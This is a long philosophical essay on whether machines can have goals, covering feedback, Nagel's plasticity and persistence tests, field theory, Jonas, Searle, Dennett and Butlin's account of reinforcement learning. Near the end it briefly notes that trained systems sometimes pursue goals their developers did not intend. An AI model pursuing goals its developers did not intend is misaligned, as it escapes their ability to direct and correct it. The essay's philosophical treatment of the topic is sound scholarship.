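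They had some reason to change the scheme. It had classed soaring flight as passive because the moving air supplies the energy, which implied that a vulture soaring towards a carcass had no purpose. But if a compass needle is purposeful because it swings back to north, then so is a pendulum that comes to rest at its lowest point. Accepting this takes away most of the theory's interest and concedes a great deal to its opponents.

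A better way to include the vulture would have been to distinguish the energy that moves a thing from the information that steers it. The vulture sees that it is drifting off course and tilts its wings, and the air supplies the energy. In the torpedo, sound affects the steering and a motor drives the propeller. In the compass, the magnetic force that depends on the needle's error also turns the needle, and nothing registers the error separately.

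To draw this distinction, we need a clearer idea of feedback than either side had. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had mainly attacked the treatment of objects as black boxes and the use of the word "teleological". Both sides had largely accepted "feedback" itself on intuitive grounds.

Negative feedback is hard to define without mentioning goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that in negative feedback the margin of error *with reference to a goal* controls an object's behaviour. This definition can't help explain what a goal is unless we can identify the goal in some other way. Taylor thought one could express the same idea by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. This version does not mention goals, but it seems to count a parachute as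 an example of negative feedback, because its fall produces the air resistance that slows it down.

Measuring how the error shrinks does not settle the matter either. A cup of tea that starts 10 degrees warmer than the room may be 5, 2.5 and 1.25 degrees warmer at equal intervals afterwards. These are the same figures as for the machine with *k* = 0.5, but nothing in the tea compares its temperature with a target. To tell the tea from a thermostatically controlled bath, we could open a window. The tea will cool to the new, lower room temperature, whereas the bath's heater will run for longer and keep the water where it was. An outside observer can do this experiment, so Wimsatt's point about intuition need not rule out the black-box method. But the observer has to interfere with the system and see what makes up for the interference.

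### Is death the goal of life?

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas objected to the words "final condition". If a goal is the condition in which a thing's behaviour ends, he argued, then the goal of a clock is to run down and the goal of life is death. He also had broader objections, about need and about whose goal a torpedo pursues.

The objection succeeds against the definition as it stands. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that a clock has no final condition towards which it *strives*, but a clock does have a final condition. When the spring is slack, the hands stop in a definite position on the dial. The definition therefore relies entirely on the word "strives", which they did not define, to distinguish a goal from a mere end.

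Adding feedback as a condition deals with both of Jonas's examples, the clock that runs down and the organism that dies. No part of an ordinary clock detects how far the spring still has to unwind and adjusts the movement to get it there sooner. A rewound clock runs down again only because the unwinding spring drives it. Living things do make corrections, but these mostly work against death. Sweating when hot and shivering when cold help keep the body in a condition in which it can stay alive, and death comes when such corrections fail.

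But this answer makes the words "final condition" unnecessary, because the definition now depends on whatever state the corrections tend to restore, and that state need not be final. A thermostat has to keep correcting the temperature, and so does a body that stays near 37 degrees. The definition should have referred to a target rather than a final condition.

The answer also doesn't help with behaviour that the paper calls purposeful but that has no feedback. A snake's strike may end with a frog in its mouth or with its jaws closing on air. Both are final conditions, and the snake doesn't correct its movement on the way to either. To show that it was after the frog, we would have to look at how it took aim, where it would have struck if the frog had been further to the left, or whether it strikes again after a miss. Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel later tried to define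 goal-directedness using such facts about what a system would do in different circumstances.

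## Can goal-directedness be defined without mentioning purposes?

In the 1950s and 1960s, Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel each argued that having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour that we can describe without words such as "goal", "purpose" or "intention". Nagel called this the system-property theory. The 1943 paper had tied purpose closely to feedback, but in Nagel's version any mechanism that produces the right pattern is sufficient. If the theory is correct, a falcon and a homing missile have goals in the same sense, and talk of goals is a convenient way to describe complicated but ordinary causes.

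### Plasticity and persistence

The pattern has two parts, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines as follows:

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, whenever a disturbance within a certain range occurs inside or outside it, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

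A hunting falcon meets both conditions. It is plastic with respect to catching prey because it makes its way to the prey from wherever it starts, and it is persistent because it changes course when the prey runs or a tree is in the way.

Nagel's favourite biological example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove more water from the blood, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into it. The water content returns to about 90% from above or below (plasticity), and does so despite the drinking and sweating (persistence).

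Nagel also gave a more formal version, which describes a system at any moment by the values of its parts. A "primary variation" is a change in one of these values that would take the system out of a state G if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, for some range of primary variations, the other values change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back.

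For example, suppose a room at 20 degrees loses 1 kilowatt of heat, and a 3-kilowatt heater replaces it by running for a third of the time. Someone opens a window, and the loss rises to 2 kilowatts. If the heater still ran for a third of the time, the room would get colder, so the increased heat loss is a primary variation. The thermostat compensates by keeping the heater on for two thirds of the time. It can compensate for losses of up to 3 kilowatts, but beyond that the room cools even with the heater always on. Nagel thought that the wider this range is, the more directively organised the system is, so goal-directedness comes in degrees.

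None of these definitions mentions life, persons or makers. If they are right, we can find out whether an artefact has a goal by disturbing it and watching what it does, and some artefacts clearly have one. A designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. As Tugby explains, a homing device that came together by accident would still be goal-directed, and a weapon might hunt down people its designer never meant to harm. The theory could not appeal to the designer's intentions anyway, because it would then explain one purposive notion by another. An objector could still ask whether a goal *in* a machine is the machine's own, but could no longer say that the machine only appears to have one.

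### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl also passes both tests, though hardly anyone thinks it is trying to reach the bottom. It rolls there from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone nudges it away.

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the "equilibrium problem", because the systems involved settle into a steady state. Nagel admitted that his tests applied to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and that a label that fits almost everything is superfluous. Caring where the marble ends up would not give it a goal, so the fact that nobody cares does not explain why it lacks one.

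Nagel thought the marble was too simple to have a goal, so he added a condition. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau therefore tries several readings, along with later amendments:

1. *At least two independent variables must govern the system.* This excludes the marble and an ideal pendulum. But suppose a pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon whose altitude slightly alters the pull of gravity. Two independent variables now govern each pendulum, but neither has acquired a goal.
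2. *At least two independent forces must restore the system.* Only gravity brings the bob back in the rubber and balloon pendulums, so this excludes them. But it lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.
3. *The restoring forces must also be coordinated.* Gravity and the magnet do not work together, so this excludes the magnetic pendulum. But the kidneys and muscles do not work together either, since each responds only to the water in the blood. The condition therefore excludes one of the theory's own best examples.
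4. *The restoring forces must be independent of the forces that deflect the system.* In all the pendulums, the restoring force matches the deflecting one, so this excludes them. But the two also match in the kidneys and muscles, because persistence requires it.
5. *The two must be independent apart from any balance that the system itself brings about.* Nagel's example was the Watt governor, whose spinning weights move outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. When the governor is detached, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights, so the balance depends on how the parts are connected. But the marble's return also depends on the structure of the bowl, and it stops if someone shatters the bowl.
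6. *The causal connection between the deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct.* This excludes the marble and includes guided missiles. Bedau replies by imagining a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon, a second pendulum and an electromagnet that runs off a distant waterfall. The temperature around it depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. All this complexity, he says, does not give the pendulum a goal.

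Bedau's replies to the first five conditions are convincing, but his reply to the sixth is weaker. The traffic affects the length of the rubber band, but the position of the bob does not affect the traffic. When the bob moves to one side, the magnet still pulls it back directly. To make *that* connection indirect, Bedau would need something like a camera that measures how far the bob has moved and a motor that pushes it back. This device would be a servomechanism, and it is much less obvious that it has no goal.

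Tugby points out that requiring negative feedback would exclude both marbles and pendulums. Bedau says in a note that definitions based on internal mechanisms such as feedback run into similar trouble, but his pendulum example does not show this. He shows that plasticity and persistence are not enough for goal-directedness and that counting variables does not help, but he does not rule out a definition that specifies the mechanism in more detail. Such a definition would still need an account of feedback that does not mention goals.

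Another option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only to a very low degree. But Nagel's range of disturbances is a poor measure of degree. A marble in a deep crater can recover from harder knocks than a marble in a saucer, yet it does not seem more goal-directed. A theory that counts the marble as goal-directed needs a better way to rank systems.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

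The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem with the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The tests concern how a system reaches an outcome, and this cat has not reached one. Its crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird or getting a bowl of cream.

On the system-property theory, the cat's behaviour makes it true that it has one goal rather than another. If the behaviour fits several goals equally well, then an observer can't tell which of them the cat has, and the theory implies that there is also no fact about which one it has.

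Machines can also fail to reach their goals, as when a homing missile follows a decoy and misses the aircraft. And when someone searches for a thing that no longer exists, like the melted-down ring, no route leads to it. The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that theories like Braithwaite's were theories of "trial and success", which ignored behaviour directed at goals nobody reaches.

The obvious repair is to define goal-directedness by what the system *would* do. The cat's crouching is then directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adjusting its movements as necessary. Nagel had already said something similar about the blood, that if it had contained more water, the kidneys would have changed their activity to suit. The repaired definition still does not mention goals or intentions.

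Tugby doubts that it will work, because philosophers have tried the same thing with dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. It seems natural to say that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. But such definitions face three kinds of counterexample, and Tugby finds similar ones in older discussions of goals:

| Problem | Example with a disposition | Example with a goal |
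|---|---|---|
| "Fink": the disposition or goal disappears when the test begins | A wire is live, but a device would cut the power the instant a conductor touched it | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, its owner would offer it salmon and it would forget the mouse |
| "Antidote": something outside prevents the usual result | A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods would absorb the radiation | A bird of prey is trying to kill, but its prey casts odd shadows that would make it miss |
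| "Mimicker": the result would occur without the disposition or goal | A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if struck it would make a noise so annoying that someone nearby would tear it apart | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared |

The philosopher David Lewis dealt with finks by requiring the object to keep the internal properties that underlie its disposition. We could similarly require the cat's mind and body to stay in the relevant state when the mouse appears. This rules out the salmon case, where what the cat wants changes, but it does not help with the shadow or cream cases.

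Another suggestion is to add "if there were no obstacles". But nobody could list every possible obstacle, from shadows to sprained paws. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivially true.

Tugby gives good reason to doubt that anyone will find a general counterfactual definition of goal-directedness, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could work. The lack of such a definition would not show that machines have no goals, just as the lack of an agreed definition of "fragile" does not show that wine glasses aren't fragile.

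It is also easier to say what a particular machine is directed at than to define goals in general. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but the room is at 12 because the heating element has broken. We can describe this obstacle in purely physical terms. If we replace the element, the temperature will rise to 20 and stay there. If we then turn the dial to 18, the room will settle at 18.

Some defenders of the theory have said that the dial represents the target, so the thermostat has a definite goal even if the room never reaches that temperature. Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to literally represent anything. He may be right, but the dial test requires only that changing one part of the device changes which temperature it restores. The cat is a harder case because it has no dial and may want mice and cream at the same time.

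### Must a goal be good for something?

Bedau thinks that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody, and that no amount of extra machinery would change this. By contrast, a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine.

To support this, Bedau imagines two ways of making the marble useful. In one, an animal keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau thinks the benefit makes the difference, because the physics of the marble and bowl has not changed.

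Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to keep in existence". Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else wants from it. A flow of water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath but is not good for it, because the whirlpool has no interests.

A thermostat can meet this condition because it keeps the householder comfortable, and a self-driving car can because it gets its passenger home. A homing missile may benefit the people who fire it. Even if it does not, Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough for someone to have believed or intended that it would. His condition therefore does not exclude artefacts, but a machine without interests of its own can meet it only through someone else's. Bedau also describes the marble instrument as *part* of a goal-directed system that includes its users, and an objector might say the same of the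 thermostat.

Bedau's condition gives an odd result for a weapon that, because of a design fault, chases people nobody wanted to harm. Suppose it follows a woman round corners and takes another street when a wall blocks its way. This benefits nobody, and nobody thought it would, so on Bedau's view the weapon is only behaving as if its goal were to hit her. But the same kind of sensors and steering explain the movements of both this weapon and one that works properly, and the woman has the same reason to expect either one round the next corner.

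Bedau could answer that a system's physical workings never settle whether it has a goal, which is what he set out to show. That would protect his use of the word but make it less useful, because we want to know a thing's goal largely to explain and predict what it does. He also says, sensibly, that being of value is necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, since rain running into a lake may be good for the fish without being directed at their welfare.

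### Goal-directedness as a basic power

Tugby suggests that we may be unable to define goal-directedness in other terms because it is a real property in its own right. Many philosophers came to a similar view of dispositions, which they call "powers". A power is directed at a result whether or not the result ever occurs. Salt, for example, is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

On this account, a goal-directed system is a complex system with a special sort of power. The system can exercise this power from various starting points and find a way to do so despite obstacles, so plasticity and persistence are features of the power. Tugby also reverses the order of explanation. The crouching cat would chase a mouse if one appeared because it is already in a state directed at catching one, not the other way round.

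On this account, a system can be directed at a goal it fails to reach, because powers often go unexercised. A thermostat is directed at 20 degrees even if an open window keeps the room at 15, and a missile is directed at its target even if it misses. A self-driving car stuck behind a fallen tree still has its destination as its goal. Tugby means the account to cover both living and non-living systems, so it does not exclude these machines for being artefacts.

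Tugby, unlike Driesch, allows that the powers of a system's parts may underlie an irreducible power directed at an end. Such a power therefore differs from Driesch's entelechy, although the two may sound alike.

Tugby's account shares one weakness with Driesch's, which is that naming a power does not tell us what it is directed at. A heat-seeking missile that follows a flare, like the torpedoes that steered for noisy decoys, may have missed its goal or be pursuing a different one. Tugby explains what kind of fact a goal is, but we still need tests like Nagel's to discover which goal a system has.

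Tugby raises two further difficulties himself. One is how plastic and persistent a power has to be to count as goal-directed. If the threshold is low enough, every power qualifies, including the solubility of salt. The other is that some goals are impossible. A computer program may spend hours searching for a proof of a false statement. If nothing can have the power to do the impossible, the program's goal can't be a power to prove that statement.

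### Does something larger guide the system?

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock explain goal-directedness by something outside the system. According to their "field theory", a goal-directed thing is always inside something larger that guides it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they give the example of a torpedo that homes in on the sound spreading from a ship. The torpedo is plastic because it can start anywhere within range of the sound. It is persistent because, if a current pushes it off course, the sound there can guide it back.

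Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition. They hold that a thing is goal-directed when a "field" guides it. A field is a physical structure that surrounds smaller things and can influence them wherever they are inside it. Physicists' fields qualify, but so do many other things. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023), they describe a "mosquito field" in the Arctic, where mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds move towards places with fewer mosquitoes.

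Their best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the guidance. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the night sky, they strayed off course, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept going straight. The shielded beetles' nerves and legs still worked, so the machinery inside a beetle cannot fully explain how it stays on course.

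Field theory solves the equilibrium problem by counting the marble as goal-directed, but only minimally, because gravity guides it to the bottom of the bowl. McShea and Babcock measure the degree of goal-directedness by how many levels of guidance are nested inside one another and how many such systems run side by side. The marble has only one level, while the beetle has several, since the sky guides the beetle and structures inside the beetle guide its smaller parts. The beetle also has other systems for avoiding obstacles and regulating its body. This measure is better than Nagel's because making the bowl deeper does not add a level.

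The theory still counts a great many things as goal-directed. Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us*, a popular article by McShea and Babcock, includes falling rocks among the things the theory explains. Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory makes too many physical processes teleological. He separates "terminal" processes, which run towards greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use such processes to stay away from equilibrium, as living things do. A marble coming to rest would presumably be terminal. A heated room is harder to classify, because its thermostat keeps it warmer than the air outside but does not maintain itself. Whether that matters depends on whether goals require self-maintenance, as organisational accounts hold.

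According to field theory, all three machines are goal-directed. The temperature of the surrounding air guides the thermostat, and heat or sound from the target guides the missile. Signals from mobile-phone masts (or satellites, in *Field goals*) guide the self-driving car. The car would presumably rank above the thermostat because it has more levels of control and more systems running in parallel. Being alive matters only because living things are usually more complex.

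But the theory is better at explaining how a thing finds its way than at explaining what its goal is. Babcock and McShea write that "it is always and only the field that directs". Yet the same lamp can guide one light-sensitive machine towards it and another away from it, depending on how each is built. Likewise, the same cold air will switch a heater on at one thermostat setting and leave it off at another. And a chess engine needs no signal from its surroundings to find its way to checkmate.

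McShea and Babcock could answer that fields can also lie inside the thing whose behaviour we are explaining. They count hormones circulating in the body as fields that guide the organs, and they treat a person's wants in much the same way. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea 2024) makes a thing's degree of agency depend on the number and depth of the fields inside it. This answer would require them to say what makes an internal state a field. A hormone spreads through the whole body, but a destination in a car's computer may take up only a few bytes of memory and does not surround anything.

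Two self-driving cars can leave the same street at the same moment, receive the same satellite signals and drive to different towns. Each car uses the signals to work out where it is, but its destination depends on the address in its memory, which a passenger typed in.

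## When a machine pursues a goal, whose goal is it?

It seems natural to say that a passenger who types an address into a self-driving car wants to get there, and that the car merely takes her. Hans Jonas developed this thought in his 1953 critique of cybernetics, arguing that the field confused serving a purpose with having one. A lifeboat, for instance, serves the purpose of rescue, but only its crew mean to rescue anyone. Jonas thought the same was true of machines that steer themselves, including the target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues had called "intrinsically purposeful".

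People still make the same point about AI. In *Hegel against the machines*, Jensen Suther grants that an AI system may have objectives, such as composing an essay, but holds that these are "always derived from and dependent on the ends of their programmers".

### The torpedo and its pilot

Jonas's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a man sits inside a torpedo and steers it at a ship. Someone is trying to hit the ship, and it is the pilot, not the hull or the rudder.
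2. The pilot can climb out and walk away. He takes his purpose with him, and the torpedo he leaves behind has none.
3. Engineers replace him with a mechanism that detects the ship and moves the rudder. They have added some equipment but no purpose.
4. The torpedo still goes where its commander wants. Since nothing inside it has a purpose, the only purpose left is the commander's.

Jonas's opponents can agree that a torpedo without any steering has no purpose. But they think a target-seeking mechanism is what makes a torpedo purposeful, so they will reject his claim that installing one adds no purpose. The purpose left with the pilot, but that doesn't show that a mechanism can't restore it. If someone takes the pump out of a well, the pumping stops, and it starts again when someone fits a different pump. Unless Jonas gives a reason to think that purpose is unlike pumping, his claim about the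 mechanism assumes what he set out to prove.

A defender might find that reason in what was lost when the mechanism replaced the pilot. The pilot had the skill to keep the torpedo pointed at the ship, but he also had reasons for using that skill, such as loyalty or fear of a court martial. If he heard that the war was over, he might turn round. The mechanism replaces only his skill. This is a better argument, but it shows only that the torpedo lacks the pilot's purposes in fighting. The torpedo might still have the simpler goal of reaching the source of a noise. Jonas himself held that only things with needs can have goals, and that living things have needs because they depend on metabolism. If he is right, the replacement step is sound, but the story of the pilot illustrates his view without supporting it.

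The last step is doubtful too. A pilot can serve his commander's purpose and also have that purpose himself, even if he has it only because he was ordered to. So the commander's wish to sink the ship doesn't show that nothing else is aiming to sink it. The commander's purpose also explains why the torpedo is in the water, but not why it swerves towards a noisy decoy, which he doesn't want it to do. To explain the swerve, we have to mention what the mechanism steers towards.

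Even if each part the engineers install is purposeless, that doesn't justify the replacement step, because no neuron in the pilot's head is trying to sink a ship either. If purposeless parts could never form something with a purpose, the pilot would have had no purpose to take away. Jonas could consistently say that such parts form a purposeful whole in the pilot but not in the torpedo. He would then have to explain what the pilot has that the torpedo lacks, which we can't learn from a list of the torpedo's parts.

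Nahas holds that every goal must belong to an agent, so for him, what the machine lacks is agency. He also explains an artefact's function by what it contributes to an agent's goal, which works well for a knife. But we can conclude from this that the torpedo serves a purpose without having one only if we already know that it is not an agent.

### Goals that nobody intended

If a machine's goal were always its maker's or user's, no machine could have a goal that nobody wanted it to have. The usual reply to Jonas relies on two cases that Tugby uses to separate a machine's goal from its designer's intentions. One is a homing device that came together by accident. The other, from Rosenblueth and Wiener, is a weapon that hunts people its designer never meant to harm.

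Such a weapon is faulty by its designer's standard, and an objector may say it is simply malfunctioning. But unlike the many faulty weapons that fail to go off or miss everything, it finds people and keeps pursuing them.

The objector can also say that neither device has a goal, because nobody gave it one. This is consistent, but it makes Jonas's conclusion less attractive. Crediting the torpedo's purpose to the commander is appealing partly because it seems to explain why the torpedo looks purposeful. The accidental device would look just as purposeful without any commander, so the objector needs another explanation for how it looks, and that explanation will probably apply to the torpedo too.

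### Searle on borrowed meaning

John Searle gave the idea of a borrowed purpose its best-known form. He wrote about intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way thoughts, sentences and pictures are *about* something. Wants have it too, because a want is always for something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, but the shopper's thought is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle later described words as having "derived" intentionality, which depends on the "intrinsic" intentionality of the mind. Other philosophers often say "original" instead of "intrinsic".

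Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, applied this idea to machines. He thought that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", although the door knows nothing. To show that computers are no different, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

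Searle then imagined the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. The robot may hammer in a nail even though he doesn't intend to move its arm. Jonas's pilot was trying to hit the ship, but the man in Searle's robot, who does all of its processing, is trying only to follow the rules. Searle concluded that the robot had no intentions either.

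One reply is that the man is only part of the robot, and that the whole robot might intend to hammer in the nail. Searle had answered a similar reply about the original room by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. But the man's calculations can control behaviour he knows nothing about. If the robot bends a nail, throws it away and fetches another, its behaviour has a pattern that he is unaware of, just as no neuron in a carpenter's head is aware of nails.

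Searle would say that such a pattern is not an intention, and that we would stop crediting the robot with intentions once we knew it was running a program. Even if he is right about understanding, the idea that machines borrow their meaning or goals from people fits symbols better than steering. Nobody could learn anything from the writing in the Chinese room if no readers of Chinese were left, but a homing missile already in flight would still turn with its target if everyone died.

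Searle also thought that a machine with a maker could have intentionality of its own. He said that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps through artificial neurons or some different chemistry. He denied only that a machine could think *solely* because it ran the right program. On his view, a computer's purposes are borrowed because of how it works rather than because somebody built it.

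### Did natural selection lend us our purposes?

Daniel Dennett argued that if a robot's purposes are borrowed, so are ours. He imagined someone who wants to see the 25th century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after the capsule, so she puts it inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with robots guarding other sleepers. Since she can't direct it while asleep, it has to make its own plans. It might spend a century on a project she would have thought foolish, and another robot might persuade it to abandon her.

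According to the borrowing view, all the robot's goals still come from the sleeper. Dennett replied that humans are in much the same position. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. We get hungry and run from danger because these tendencies helped our ancestors' genes spread, much as the robot looks for energy because that helps keep the sleeper alive. If a goal is not your own when an outside process gave it to you for something else's benefit, then your hunger is not your own either.

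Few people will accept that conclusion. People who use contraception act against the "interests" of their genes, and we do not think they are failing to pursue their real goals. It is more reasonable to reject the assumption that a goal that came from outside must belong to someone else.

Dennett acknowledged that the two cases differ in an important way, because the sleeper has purposes while natural selection has no foresight and wants nothing. A defender of the borrowing view can therefore say that our purposes are original because there was nobody to borrow them from. But then whether your hunger is your own would depend on a fact about the distant past. If we discovered that we had superintelligent creators, as Putnam imagined, we would change our account of why people get hungry, but a hungry woman would still want dinner for herself and not on her creators' behalf. So having a designer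 is not enough to make the robot's purposes someone else's either.

This does not prove that the robot has purposes. Searle could agree that having a designer makes no difference and still deny that a robot that only runs a program has purposes. As part of his theory of the "intentional stance", Dennett drew the more radical conclusion that there is no deeper fact about what people or machines really mean, beyond the interpretation that makes the best sense of their design and behaviour.

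### Can a thing's history give it a goal?

Dennett's argument suggests that natural selection can give rise to purposes, and some philosophers have built theories on this idea. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. Wright treated goals similarly. On his account, an animal acts for the sake of an outcome only if it acts as it does *because* doing so tends to bring that outcome about.

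Wright's account of functions is too broad. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a hose that leaks gas and poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function. Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying or selection. A heart's "proper function" is what earlier hearts did that helped bring about more hearts. The leak has no such function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned people.

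Dennett used a vending machine to show how history might determine what an artefact is doing. The machine is built to accept American quarters. From 1966 to 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as quarters, and the machine responds to both coins in the same way. If someone ships it to Panama and it accepts a quarter-balboa, it might be correctly detecting that coin or mistaking it for a quarter, and its internal workings don't determine which. Dennett agreed with Millikan that the answer depends on whether someone in Panama selected the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas; if it arrived there by mistake, its first response to one has no meaning.

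History-based accounts explain how a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can no longer pump is still *for* pumping, because of what earlier hearts did. But these accounts also imply that a homing device that came together by accident has no function, even if it homes perfectly. If goals depend on the same sort of history, it has no goal either. Butlin accepts a similar result about a chance replica of a person, like Davidson's duplicate from the swamp. He thinks it would not immediately be an agent, since it has never learned anything.

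A history of selection can give a thing a function without giving it a goal. Hearts evolved by natural selection, but no heart is trying to do anything. The newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest is a harder case. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because it leaves the chick with fewer rivals for food, but the chick presumably does not know this. Anyone who explains goals by history therefore has to say what kind of history produces a goal as well as a function.

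### Butlin on reinforcement learning

Butlin's answer depends on the difference between two methods of training machines. In supervised learning, a system receives an input, produces an output and then receives the correct answer. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned this way. If it mislabelled a panda, the training procedure adjusted its connections to make "panda" a more likely answer for that picture. AlexNet's answer did not affect which picture came next.

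In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a number called a reward, without being given the correct answer. It receives a reward after it acts, and its action also affects the situation it faces next. It has to learn which actions lead to the most total reward, so the best action may bring no immediate reward.

A system called DQN learned to play Atari video games in this way, with changes in the score as its reward. It estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each action, it uses the following error to correct its estimate:

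reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (old estimate)

Here γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a simple game, the player can take a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or fetch a key, which earns nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and suppose that the system corrects each error in full. It tries actions at random at first, and its estimates change as follows:

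| Game | What the system does | Value of taking the coin | Value of fetching the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fetches the key and opens the door | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Fetches the key and opens the door | 1 | 9 | 10 |

When the system fetches the key in game 2, its estimate for the door is still 0, so its estimate for the key stays at 0. In game 3, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The key now has a higher value than the coin, so the system will fetch the key, which earns nothing by itself, instead of taking a guaranteed point. It does this because fetching the key has led to a reward later, which is close to what Wright required of goal-directed behaviour. DQN uses a neural network instead of a table, but credit for a reward passes back to earlier actions in the same way.

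According to Butlin, a system has goals if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it has never learned to do one thing for the sake of another. DQN has, so Butlin counts it as a minimal kind of agent. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* further argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

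Butlin also considered language models of GPT-3's generation and concluded that a model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, because its predictions do not affect the text it receives next in training. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, such as repairing software, in which each command changes what the model receives next. By Butlin's test, models trained this way do have goals.

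The test gives stranger results in other cases. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. Butlin holds that DQN is an agent and its imitator is not, because only DQN's training was sensitive to the consequences of its actions. He also says that DQN remains an agent if engineers switch off its learning. Yet if they then made the door worthless, both systems would keep fetching the key. Their histories explain how they came to behave this way, but the difference between those histories doesn't affect what they will do next.

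Butlin does not count a system as an agent if it only plans ahead using a model that its programmers supplied, because it has not learned anything. That would exclude a chess engine that relies on rules and a scoring method written by programmers. But the engine plays differently when someone changes its target, and that seems at least as good a reason to credit it with a goal as DQN's training is. Learning from rewards may therefore be only one way for a machine to acquire a goal.

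### Is training more like making a tool or raising an animal?

Even if Butlin is right that DQN has a goal, an objector can say that the goal really belongs to its engineers, who chose the reward and so used training to make a tool that does what they want.

Training resembles toolmaking in some ways. Engineers choose the tasks and the reward, stop when they are satisfied with the performance, and can discard a system they don't like. But they do not choose each connection in a neural network the way a toolmaker chooses the shape of a blade. The training procedure changes the connections in response to feedback, and the engineers may have to run experiments to find out what the system has learned. Trained systems sometimes pursue something their developers did not intend, so the developers' intentions cannot be what determines the systems' goals.

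Butlin compares training with natural selection. In both, feedback from an environment determines which features persist, so we can explain those features by their effects. He admits the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection changes a population over generations, while learning changes a single system. Reinforcement learning is more like an animal's learning in this respect. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them, much as DQN learns to repeat actions that raise the score.

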